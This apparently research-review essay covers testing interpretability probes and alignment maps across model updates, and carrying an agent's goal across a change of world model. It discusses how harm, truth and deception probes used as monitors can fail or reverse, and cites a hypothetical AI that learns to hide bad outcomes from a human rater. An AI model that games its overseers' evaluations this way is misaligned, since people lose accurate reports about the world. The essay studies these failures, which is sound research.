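The AUC of a probe, the fit of a transport map and the match between two features all depend on the texts researchers use to measure them. To find out which of two coextensive properties a representation tracks, researchers need to run both versions of the model on texts that contain one property without the other.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) says that part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the input is an instance of the concept, and if removing or changing that part removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. Texts that distinguish the concept from its rivals test whether the part responds to the right inputs, and interventions test its role in the predictions.

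Freiesleben also distinguishes between defining a concept by listing everything it applies to and defining it by the conditions a thing has to meet. A labelled test set is a list, and many different conditions can fit the same list. One well-known image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If every wolf in the test photographs stands in snow and no husky does, the classifier gets a perfect score, but a photograph of a husky in snow would reveal the error.

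### From rivals to contrast sets

Engineers first list rival referents. For the company's personal-data probe, these might be "long number", "formal letter" and "addressed to a named customer". Engineers can find candidates in the most common words in the positive examples and in the texts the probe scores highest. They can also look in the fine-tuning data, since the update may have made the model more sensitive to whatever its examples had in common.

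Engineers then write a contrast set, which includes texts with each rival property but no personal data, and texts with personal data but without each rival. Three rivals require at most six types of text. More are needed if the probe might track a combination, such as "personal data in a formal letter". Personal data and three rivals can be present or absent in 16 combinations, and ten properties make 1,024, so in practice engineers have to choose the most plausible ones.

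Next, they run the contrast set through both versions of the model and compare the probe's average score for each type of text. This response profile shows which types of text the probe responds to, whereas the AUC combines all the types into one number. Finally, they intervene on the activations to test whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

Researchers can also vary the labels instead of the texts. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to separate true from not-true statements, then measured how far its boundary moved when they changed the working definition of "true". If a small change in the definition moves the boundary far, several rival referents probably fit the original labels about equally well.

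### A baseline that sees only the text

A probe meant to detect harmful requests may instead be detecting the wording such requests usually have. XSTest was a good starting point for Tsatsos because its safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. To measure how well the remaining differences in wording separated the two groups, Tsatsos also trained classifiers on the text of the prompts alone. The best one, which counted sequences of three to five characters, had an AUC of 0.728 on types of prompt it hadn't been trained on. Classifiers that counted words reached 0.68, and one that used only the prompt's length reached 0.51. The probes on the four base models beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20.

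Tsatsos then applied the same probes and text classifiers to a second set, made up of 655 toxic and 1,319 benign but harmful-sounding prompts from OR-Bench, plus 500 ordinary instructions. The text classifier separated the toxic prompts from the harmful-sounding benign ones with an AUC of 0.640.

| Base model | Toxic prompts flagged | Benign prompts that sound harmful flagged | Ordinary instructions flagged | AUC, toxic against benign that sound harmful | Lead over text classifier |
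|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 67% | 29% | 3% | 0.747 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 35% | 1% | 0.669 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 42% | 3% | 0.702 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81% | 29% | 0% | 0.840 | 0.20 |

A probe would flag benign prompts that sound harmful about as rarely as ordinary instructions if it tracked only harm, and about as often as toxic prompts if it tracked only the appearance of harm. All four probes fall in between, so they partly track the appearance of harm. Without the benign prompts that sound harmful, the probes would have looked excellent, because their AUC for separating toxic prompts from ordinary instructions was between 0.944 and 0.998. In that comparison, the prompts that sound harmful are almost exactly the ones that are harmful.

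If a probe outperforms the text classifier, it uses more than the classifier's word and character counts, but the extra information may not be about harm. The classifier learned from only 450 prompts. If "kill" appeared in them and "strangle" didn't, nothing in its training links the two words, whereas a language model's training does. A probe could therefore outperform the classifier by detecting alarming language more reliably. Tsatsos also notes that OR-Bench's labels come from the benchmark's own moderation, so they are a rough standard of what is harmful.

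### Repeating the comparison after an update

As mentioned earlier, the same probes flagged more of the benign prompts that sound harmful after distillation. This could mean that the probes had come to respond more to the appearance of harm, or that all the scores had risen. The response profile can distinguish the two. Let m be the average score of a group of prompts, and calculate

r = (m_sounds harmful − m_ordinary) / (m_harmful − m_ordinary)

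where "sounds harmful" stands for the benign prompts that do. If the harmful prompts sound equally alarming, r is 0 for a probe that responds only to harm and 1 for a probe that responds only to its appearance. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change r.

In the following invented example, the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 1 and the probe flags everything above 0.

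| | Average: ordinary, sounds harmful, harmful | r | Benign prompts that sound harmful flagged | AUC, harmful against ordinary | AUC, harmful against sounds harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | −3, −0.6, 1 | 0.6 | 27% | 0.998 | 0.87 |
| New model, all scores higher | −2.2, 0.2, 1.8 | 0.6 | 58% | 0.998 | 0.87 |
| New model, more response to appearance | −3, 0.2, 1 | 0.8 | 58% | 0.998 | 0.71 |

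The AUC against ordinary prompts is the same in all three rows, and the false alarms are the same in both new models. A new threshold would be enough for the first new model, but the second needs a different probe. Tsatsos's results look more like a general rise in scores, because the AUC for separating toxic prompts from benign ones that sound harmful hardly changed.

Even on a contrast set, an unchanged total can hide a change in which prompts the probe gets right. The text classifier can help reveal this change because it doesn't use the model, so its answers stay the same after an update. Suppose it classifies 64 of 100 prompts correctly. The old probe gets 46 of those 64 right and 24 of the other 36, where the wording is misleading. After the update, the probe gets 60 of the 64 right and 10 of the 36. The total is 70 both times, but accuracy on the prompts with misleading wording has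 dropped from 67% to 28%, which suggests that the probe now relies more on the wording.

### Interchange interventions

Researchers can use an interchange intervention to see what the model does with a representation. They copy part of the activation from a run on one input, called the source, into a run on another, called the base. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) notes that this method is also called activation patching. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du et al.) uses it to compare where base and post-trained models process facts. To test what a representation refers to, researchers state beforehand what the replaced part stands for and use that to predict the output.

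Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small network that takes four inputs, each 0 or 1, and decides whether the two pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. A natural algorithm for this first checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In the network, two neurons encode a = |x₁ − x₂|, the difference within the first pair, and two others encode b = |x₃ − x₄|. The output is

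y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

which is 0 if the pairs are alike and 0.01 if they aren't.

The hypothesis is that the first two neurons stand for "the first pair matches", and a rival is that they stand for the first input, x₁. The base input is 1, 1, 1, 0. Its first pair matches and its second doesn't, so a is 0, b is 1 and the network answers "not alike". We then replace the first two neurons' values with the values they take on a source input.

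| Source | New a | Network's answer | Prediction if they stand for "first pair matches" | Prediction if they stand for x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | Alike | Alike | Alike |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Not alike | Not alike | Alike |

With the source 0, 1, 0, 0, both hypotheses predict the right answer. The source 0, 0, 0, 0 rules out the rival hypothesis that the intervention copies only x₁. Its x₁ is 0 and the base's x₂ is 1, so copying x₁ alone would break the match in the base's first pair, while copying "the first pair matches" would preserve it. Interventions therefore also need inputs for which the competing hypotheses predict different answers.

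If the predictions hold for every such replacement, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. More formally, there has to be a translation τ from the network's states to the algorithm's, and a translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm, such that

τ(Run(network after i)) = Run(algorithm after ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. One gets the same result by intervening on the network and translating the outcome as by translating the intervention and running the algorithm. For large models, researchers test a sample of replacements and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share in which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

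*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains that a language model rarely stores a variable in a few dedicated neurons. Researchers therefore convert the activation to new coordinates with an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, replace some of those coordinates, and convert back with φ⁻¹. Distributed alignment search trains φ so that the model's outputs after the replacement match the algorithm's as often as possible. In the original version of this method, φ is a rotation.

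### The same intervention on two versions

To compare two versions of a model, researchers fit the alignment map on the old version and check that both versions solve the task without intervention. They then apply the old map unchanged to the new version, using the same input pairs, and compare the results with the predictions of the old algorithm and a rival algorithm. They also fit a new map of the same type on the new version.

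| Old map, old algorithm | Old map, rival algorithm | New map, old algorithm | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Passes | No change |
| Fails | Fails | Passes | Relocation |
| Fails | Passes | Fails | Referent change |
| Fails | Passes | Passes | Relocation and referent change |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Erasure, or a form that maps of this type can't find |

Testing only with a newly fitted map would miss some of these differences. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an abstraction can carry over to a model with different internal coordinates, and that agreement under interventions doesn't show where the model represents each variable. If we used only the old map, a variable that had moved would look as if it had been erased.

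### Alignment maps that fit anything

A newly fitted map is good evidence only if the fit could have failed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, if the map φ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for every possible output, each layer has some activation that produces it.

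Roughly, the reason is that a replacement mixes coordinates from two inputs into a combination that normally no single input would produce. An unrestricted φ⁻¹ can turn that combination into any activation, including one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Researchers then attribute to the network a computation that the map performs.

Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. They used sentences in which two people, such as Juana and Kristi, find something and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm had one variable for the order of the names. An eight-layer nonlinear map aligned it with a 410-million-parameter Pythia model with nearly perfect accuracy, both before training and at every stage of it, although the model only started to learn the task at around step 3,000. Nonlinear maps also aligned the algorithm with two smaller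 models that never learned the task.

A company that fitted such a map after every update could conclude each time that its model still used the same algorithm, even if the update had replaced all the weights with random numbers.

One response is to restrict the map. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only rotations and reflections, the map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But this restriction assumes that models encode variables linearly, and their paper cites growing evidence that some concepts are encoded nonlinearly. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a restricted map may miss a real variable, while an unrestricted one can find a variable that isn't there.

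Another reply is to test the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low. In their main experiments, the maps also worked on unseen sentences, so holding back some sentences wasn't enough. For personal data, the test pairs should therefore have new names, number formats and kinds of document.

Researchers can also fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights, as a control. If the map does almost as well there, its success on the trained model is weak evidence about what that model learned. If the old map works on the new version without being refitted, that is better evidence that the update preserved something than the success of a new map, which is fitted to whatever changed. The original interpretation could still have been wrong.

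### Linear maps can invent variables too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) finds that restricting the map to linear functions doesn't fully solve the problem, because a linear map can combine a direction that only separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output.

Imagine that an activation consists of two numbers, g and n. The first records the gender of a sentence's subject, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and no later layer uses it. The second determines whether the verb is singular or plural, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". Both subjects are singular, so their activations are (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Now choose g and z = g + n/2 as the new coordinates, which is an invertible linear change. The man's z is −1.5 and the woman's is 0.5. If one replaces the man's z with the woman's and leaves g alone, n has to satisfy

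−1 + n/2 = 0.5

so n is 3 and the model writes "the man are". The intervention makes it look as if the subject's gender determined the number of the verb, but the model makes no such connection.

The researchers created this effect in Pythia-1B using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They also found a less obvious case in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. One plausible algorithm for this uses a variable for whether to carry a one. If the model has such a variable, replacing its value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, where there is no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the more flexible maps found one that produced the predicted changes. However, the model hardly needed this variable, since removing the two dimensions containing it lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1%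 to 98.8%.

The removal test isn't conclusive, because other parts of a model can make up for what is missing. The researchers therefore also moved activations within the two dimensions and recorded how the output changed. The direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output. For real subject-verb agreement in number, the two directions could be aligned.

*Parasite Features* also proves a version of the result for rotations, under stricter assumptions. If an update preserves both unrelated directions, the old map will pass on the new version, and the update will appear to have preserved a variable that the model never used. Engineers should therefore repeat the removal test on both versions.

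### A direction that reverses during a conversation

These comparisons attribute any difference between two versions to the update. But a direction's meaning can apparently change without one. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, asked the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They followed each question with "Yes" or "No", recorded the activation at the answer, and trained a linear classifier to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. To see how well its direction worked later in a conversation, they calculated the margin

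Σᵢ [s(qᵢ, factual answer) − s(qᵢ, non-factual answer)]

where s is the classifier's score and the sum runs over all questions qᵢ. If the margin is negative, the direction has reversed.

The factual answer to a question is normally also the one the model would give. To separate the two, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was opposite day and added two examples of wrong answers. The model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the margin became negative. They suggest that the direction had tracked something closer to the answer expected of the model than to the facts. They then retrained the classifier, including opposite-day prompts with the correct labels, to find a direction that stayed the same in both situations.

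The new direction also reversed, but only on certain topics. The researchers replayed one conversation about whether the model is conscious, and another about chakras in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. By the end, the margin was roughly the same on general science questions but negative on questions about the conversation's topic. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the direction reversed each time the model switched sides. Science fiction stories had much less effect.

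Lampinen and colleagues think that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. If that is right, the direction may have stood for "true according to this role" all along, and the label "factual" was wrong. Alternatively, its referent may have changed during the conversation. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, but a monitor that treated the direction as a measure of truth would be wrong in either case.

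The effect of steering can also reverse. A direction that made the model more likely to answer "Yes" in short prompts made it more likely to answer "No" after the conversation about chakras. The direction kept its usual effect in the conversation about consciousness, so a successful test in one long conversation doesn't guarantee success in another.

The study covers few conversations, and most of its results come from one model. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed a similar but weaker effect, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little change. Still, a contrast set of short prompts, or of general questions at the end of a long conversation, could miss such a reversal. To test an update, engineers should run both versions on the same contrast pairs, placed after several long conversations on the same topic. If the margin reverses in both versions, the update didn't cause the reversal.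 If it reverses only in the new one, the update has changed how context affects the representation.

Training can also change what a concept includes. Researchers reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning can change which conduct a model represents as deceptive, so that a general deception probe no longer covers that conduct.

### Causal history and rivals nobody listed

If reference depends on causal history, no test of the finished model can settle what its representations refer to, because models with different histories can have identical weights. For example, one company might fine-tune a model on real customer records, and another might fine-tune the same model on invented records that happen to match them word for word. On a causal account, the first company's model may have representations of real customers, while the second's are about nobody. Contrast sets can't detect this difference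 because they vary the causes present in a prompt, not the ones that shaped the model in training.

Some traces of a model's training history survive in its activations. In *Language models' activations linearly encode training-order recency*, researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on two similar data sets in sequence. A linear probe could then distinguish entities from the two sets with 90% accuracy, even when those entities weren't in the probe's training data. This is evidence about when the model learned something, but it doesn't show whether a customer record was real. To establish that, a company would have to keep records of its training data.

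In practice, contrast sets rule out only the rival referents that someone thought of. Tsatsos's probes did well when safe and unsafe prompts shared the same alarming words, but much worse on benign prompts that other people had written to sound harmful. Lampinen and colleagues corrected their direction for opposite day, but it then failed in conversations about chakras.

Engineers can look for rival referents missing from their list by running both versions of the model on unlabelled traffic and reading the texts whose probe scores changed most. If most of these are appointment reminders, "appointment reminder" belongs on the list. But this method only finds rivals that the two versions score differently. If the probe had responded to appointment reminders from the start, their scores could be the same in both versions, and engineers would have no reason to read them.

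## Carrying a goal across a change of world model

A goal, like a probe, can become outdated when the model it depends on changes. Suppose engineers give an agent the goal of keeping personal data private, and define that goal using a concept in the agent's model of the world. If the agent later adopts a better model with different concepts, someone has to decide what the goal means in the new model.

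Researchers were writing about this problem more than a decade before the experiments on frozen probes, using arguments and theorems about idealised agents. None of the experiments on updated models described so far shows the referent of a deployed model's goal changing in this way.

### Ontological crises

In this literature, an agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its world model. De Blanc (2011) explains in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that an agent that replaces its ontology faces a crisis if its goal makes sense only in the old one. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, where temperature depends on the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the new ontology may not include them.

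One solution is to define the goal by the agent's inputs, which stay the same when its ontology changes. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI does this by maximising the values that arrive in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because programmers care about the outside world, for which the reward is only a proxy, and the agent may try to manipulate whatever produces the reward.

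### Matching two models by their behaviour

De Blanc instead translates the goal. Call the old ontology O₀ and the new one O₁. The programmers have written a utility function U₀, which gives each state of O₀ a number for how desirable it is. De Blanc looks for a map φ from the new states to the old ones, so that the agent can value a new state by looking up its old counterpart. The map is stochastic, which means that a new state j can correspond to several old states i with different probabilities φ(i|j). The new utility is the average

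U₁(j) = Σᵢ U₀(i) φ(i|j)

The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action x, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. A matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states after action x, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state.

A good φ should depend only on how the two models behave, because the names of their states are arbitrary. If the models are identical apart from those names, φ should match their states exactly, and if they are nearly identical, φ should come close. To measure closeness, de Blanc adds a second map ψ from old states to new ones, which he writes as φ⁻¹ although it needn't be a true inverse. One can then predict the result of an action in the new model by translating the starting state into the old model, acting there,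 and translating the result back. This should agree with acting directly in the new model, so in matrix form ψT₀ˣφ should agree with T₁ˣ. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict the same observations.

De Blanc therefore chooses φ and ψ to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where D adds up the KL divergences of the matrices' columns. If the direct prediction is certain and the detour gives the same result a probability of q, that column contributes −log q. (The printed formula has an extra map in the last two terms, which would make the matrix sizes disagree. This version follows de Blanc's explanation of it.)

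Unlike a map between activations, this method needs no paired prompts, only the two models' transition and observation probabilities.

### The corridor that was longer than expected

In de Blanc's worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and stays put if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U₀ is (0, 0, 0, 1). The agent then learns that the corridor has five locations.

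A simple search from random starting points found several local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Since only old location 4 has any utility, the new utilities are the last row, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The agent should go to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

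De Blanc mentions a less natural answer, which is to stop at new location 4 because the corridor is longer than the agent thought. The observations rule this out. If φ matched new location 4 with the old right end, the old model would predict that the agent sees the right end there, while the new model predicts that it sees neither end. The detour would give the correct observation a probability of zero, so the negative log of that probability would be infinite.

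The match is much worse in the middle. If the agent is at new location 3 and moves right, it reaches location 4 with certainty. In the detour, φ places it at old location 2 or 3 with about equal probability. Moving right takes it to old location 3 or 4, which ψ translates back to new location 3 with probability 14%, location 4 with 36% and location 5 with 50%. This column contributes −log 0.36, or about 1.02 nats. The same action at the right end contributes nothing, so this goal happens to lie where the two models match exactly.

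### When the map doesn't settle the goal

If the programmers had wanted the agent to stand at old location 3, U₀ would have been (0, 0, 1, 0). The same map would then give the new utilities (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), so the agent would value new location 4 most and new location 3 about half as much.

This may not be what the programmers meant. In the old corridor, "third from the left" and "next to the right end" described the same location, but in the new one they describe locations 3 and 4, respectively. U₀ only attached a number to a state, so it didn't record which description the programmers had in mind, and no method that uses only U₀ and the two models can recover it.

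Symmetry can leave a goal even less determined. Imagine three identical rooms in a ring, and an agent that can move clockwise or anticlockwise and wants to be in room A. Its new model also has three identical rooms in a ring, under different names. One can match room A with any of the new rooms with zero mismatch, as long as the other two follow in the same order. The goal could therefore be any of the three rooms, as in Putnam's permutation argument. Averaging the three maps would give every room a utility of ⅓, so the agent would no longer care where it was. If the agent remembers which room it was in when it changed models, that memory could single out one map, but de Blanc's criterion doesn't use it.

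De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It is infeasible to compute for large ontologies, and it assumes that the agent's possible actions and observations stay the same. He leaves open how to handle continuous models or new sensors, and suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their view of the world changes.

### Values that depend on hidden variables

In de Blanc's examples, the programmers wrote the old ontology and can inspect it. If the goal is to do what a person wants, the old ontology is in that person's head. John Wentworth describes the resulting difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020).

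Wentworth models a person as an ideal reasoner with a causal model of the world. Some variables in the model are observed, such as the light reaching the person's eyes, but most are latent, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, and the person can only infer them. Human values depend mostly on latent variables. Someone who wants a missing friend to be happy wants more than to believe that the friend is happy, and may never find out whether it is true.

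An AI meant to satisfy these values has to find what the latent variables correspond to, either in its own model or in the world. The pointers problem is to specify what they correspond to, if anything, and what "correspond" means. Some latent variables correspond to nothing. For example, a person may value the happiness of ghosts, but a better model of the world has no ghosts.

De Blanc's method shows how such a goal can disappear. Suppose the old model has two states that differ only in whether a ghost is happy. They look the same to the agent, and nothing it does can change one into the other. The new model replaces them with a single state. The probabilities in each column of φ have to add up to 1, so the method can't indicate that the ghost has no counterpart. Matching the new state half to each old one gives the smallest mismatch. If a happy ghost was worth 1 and an unhappy one 0, the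 agent's utility is now ½, whatever it does.

Asking the person doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. A genocide is taking place in some of these worlds, but only some of their pictures show evidence of it, mostly from news reports. The person ranks the worlds with visible evidence low and doesn't notice the genocide in the others, so the AI learns that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news. It has learned to satisfy the person's estimate of how good the world is.

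If the AI instead describes its possible actions and asks the person to rank them, the person has to predict the consequences. People often can't, and some actions may not fit their concepts at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fit a premodern thinker's concepts. If the AI watches how the person behaves, it misses everything the person values but can't affect, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet.

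The AI can therefore use either the person's model of the world, which may give wrong predictions, or its own, which may not contain the variables that the person cares about.

### Pointers that can grow in several directions

A goal can become ambiguous even when its concept refers to something real. Training makes a model's concepts only as precise as the training task requires. Developers connect a goal to one of these concepts through a pointer, which may be a word, a set of examples or a direction in activation space. The pointer resolution problem is that, as the model learns finer distinctions, the pointer may fit several more precise concepts equally well.

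For instance, a company's agent might start with a rough concept of personal data that covers names, addresses and phone numbers. A more capable version also distinguishes scrambled customer IDs, voice recordings, and movement patterns that could identify a person. The original examples include none of these, so they are consistent with any choice of which new categories count as personal data.

Moral concepts can have the same problem. An 18th-century altruist might ask whether animals have souls in order to decide whether to eat meat. A modern listener can answer yes or no, or explain that the decision should depend on whether animals can suffer. This explanation replaces the altruist's concept with one the listener thinks the altruist would prefer, and somebody has to judge whether the replacement is fair.

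One proposed remedy is to keep training the model on the intended goal while its concepts develop, so that its concept of the goal becomes more precise along with its other concepts. Developers then need a good specification of the goal from the start, because a model trained on a poor proxy may develop a precise concept of the proxy instead.

It is also unclear whether a concept always has a right extension. A discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification* uses the example of a diamond that someone takes apart molecule by molecule and then reassembles. One participant assumes that "diamond" has a true boundary covering such cases, because without one a method for identifying concepts could not be right or wrong, and nobody could guarantee that it is safe. Another replies that the true concept can leave ambiguous cases unresolved. This seems reasonable for a concept, but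 an agent choosing between two plans can't always leave their value undecided. It would need a further rule, such as avoiding plans that depend on an unresolved case.

### Natural latents

A more hopeful line of research looks for concepts that are certain to survive a change of model. In *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* (2025), Wentworth argues that an agent benefits from building its goals on such concepts, since they will keep working as it learns more. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell proved which latent variables have this property under certain assumptions.

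They consider two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Their models may be completely different inside, but each has a latent variable that explains why X₁ and X₂ are related. Given its value, the two parts are independent. For Alice's latent variable Λ, this means

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

which Wentworth and Lorell call mediation. Their second condition, redundancy, is that either part alone is enough to work out Λ. If H measures the uncertainty that remains, in bits, this means

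H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. An example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are two portions of the gas some distance apart. Measuring either portion gives a very good estimate of the temperature, so redundancy approximately holds. Given the temperature, the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one portion give almost no further information about those in the other, so mediation approximately holds too.

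If Alice's Λ is a natural latent, then it is a function of any latent variable Λ′ in Bob's model that satisfies mediation. If someone who knew Λ′ could still be uncertain about Λ, then learning X₁ would tell them something new about X₂, because both X₁ and X₂ reveal Λ. But mediation means that X₁ adds no information about X₂ for someone who already knows Λ′, so Λ′ must determine Λ.

Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that no other latent variable has this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because X₁ trivially satisfies mediation. So if Alice's Λ has to be a function of whatever Bob uses, it has to be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂, which means that Λ satisfies redundancy.

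Preserving a goal requires a translation in this direction. If Λ = f(Λ′), an agent that has replaced Alice's model with Bob's can still compute its old utility function as U₀(f(Λ′)). In de Blanc's temperature example, the agent could keep its goal after switching to quantum physics, even though the old model's atoms don't carry over, as long as the assumptions hold.

Suppose Alice's latent variable records both a coin's bias and whether a ghost haunts the coin, and the ghost has no effect on how the coin lands. Mediation holds because the bias explains everything that two batches of flips have in common. But neither batch reveals anything about the ghost, so redundancy fails, and Bob can leave the ghost out of his model without changing any predictions.

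The theorem also covers conditions that hold only approximately. If mediation fails by at most ε_med bits and redundancy by at most ε_red, then

H(Λ | Λ′) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

In Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Every bias is equally likely in advance. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The second batch nearly always gives the same majority as the first, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits on average. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half.

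### The limits of the guarantee

The theorem proves that a translation f exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. The agents also have to agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and a natural latent for a given division may not exist.

The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is demanding, because an agent usually replaces its model to get better predictions. In de Blanc's example, the two models disagree about how many steps it takes to walk the length of the corridor. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this by requiring agreement only about X₁ and X₂, so a goal can survive if it depends on something that both models predict equally well.

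*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) had pointed out that approximate agreement in predictions isn't enough. Suppose one agent gives a rival theory a weight of one in 2⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, and another ignores it. Their predictions are almost identical by KL divergence. But if a coin is fair under the main theory, the rival theory predicts 50 heads in a row, and the coin lands heads 50 times, the first agent now finds the two theories equally likely. The structure of a very unlikely theory can therefore affect an agent's concepts while hardly changing its predictions. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar weakness in KL divergence when they compared the final activations of two networks.

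In a discussion of the result, one participant doubted that two realistic agents trained on somewhat different data would differ in this way. Another questioned whether concepts should survive so much new evidence, since a single decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up a system. That is a fair point about scientific concepts, but it means the same experiment could leave an agent without a guaranteed way to translate its goal into the new world model.

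A world may also contain too many natural latents. Robert Adragna points out that each subset of a collection of dogs might have its own, such as whatever three-legged grey dogs have in common. One reply is that some latents are natural over much larger parts of the world than others, and that agents have more reason to use these. This may favor "dog" over "three-legged grey dog", but it doesn't guarantee that the concepts in human values are among the widespread ones.

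Researchers have hardly tested the theory on such concepts. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) observes that Wentworth and Lorell mostly use examples such as gases, coins, dogs and trees, and rarely ones like friendship or loyalty. It proposes working through a wider range of cases, including monogamy and consciousness. A reader suggests honesty, and asks whether someone who puts out poison that ants mistake for food is being dishonest. If the answer is no because people don't communicate with ants, a far more intelligent AI might apply the same reasoning to people.

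### Whether models converge on the same concepts

These doubts would matter less if capable models ended up with the same concepts. Three hypotheses predict something like this. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of minds will use the same summaries of the world because those summaries are useful for prediction. The universality hypothesis of Olah and colleagues is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues is that large networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

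Stakenborg (2026), in *An Ontology of Representations*, accepts that today's models converge to some extent and doesn't dispute the theorems about natural latents, but she argues that neither shows every capable model will share our ontology. Current models have similar architectures and learn from photographs, text and code that people produced, at the scale on which people live, which is enough to explain the convergence. A model trained only on quantum simulations or on the structure of galaxies might have concepts that don't map onto ours.

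She also argues that physics doesn't supply a single ontology for models to converge on. Temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules in an ideal gas, but a gas of photons, which have no mass, also has a temperature. Even in classical physics, defining entropy requires choosing how finely to divide a system's possible states, and the microscopic laws don't determine that choice. In her view, physics is a patchwork of theories that work at different scales, often with abrupt transitions between them.

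The photon example is consistent with the theorem about natural latents. The theorem requires only that temperature be a function of the other model's variables for a given pair of observations, and the function can differ from pair to pair. But someone has to choose those observations, and two agents with different instruments or interests might choose different ones. Stakenborg concludes that convergence depends on how developers train their models. A training method that relied less on human data could weaken convergence.

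In a reply to the essay, a reader describes informal experiments that partly support each side. A network that could memorise its training text learned nothing that transferred to new text, but the same architecture learned concepts that did transfer when given too much text to memorise, so convergence isn't automatic. However, a signal based on which items occur near each other in time worked on both text and gene expression, and the reader doubts that shared training data alone can explain this.

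*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that concepts depend on goals. For example, two agents might see the same 6-by-6 grid, have the same ability to recolour its squares, and differ only in their goals. One earns points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half, while the other earns them for a white border and a black centre. If both need short programs, the first will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "border" and "centre".

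A reply on the same page defends the natural abstraction hypothesis by arguing that weak or narrow agents may use different subsets of the natural concepts, but agents with general abilities eventually need nearly all of them. People can't see radio waves, for instance, but found the concept useful once they were capable enough. Other concepts are possible but would take far more data or computing power. The reply also concedes that the hypothesis would be false if general, capable agents with different goals failed to converge. The grid doesn't test this, because neither agent needs general abilities to play the game.

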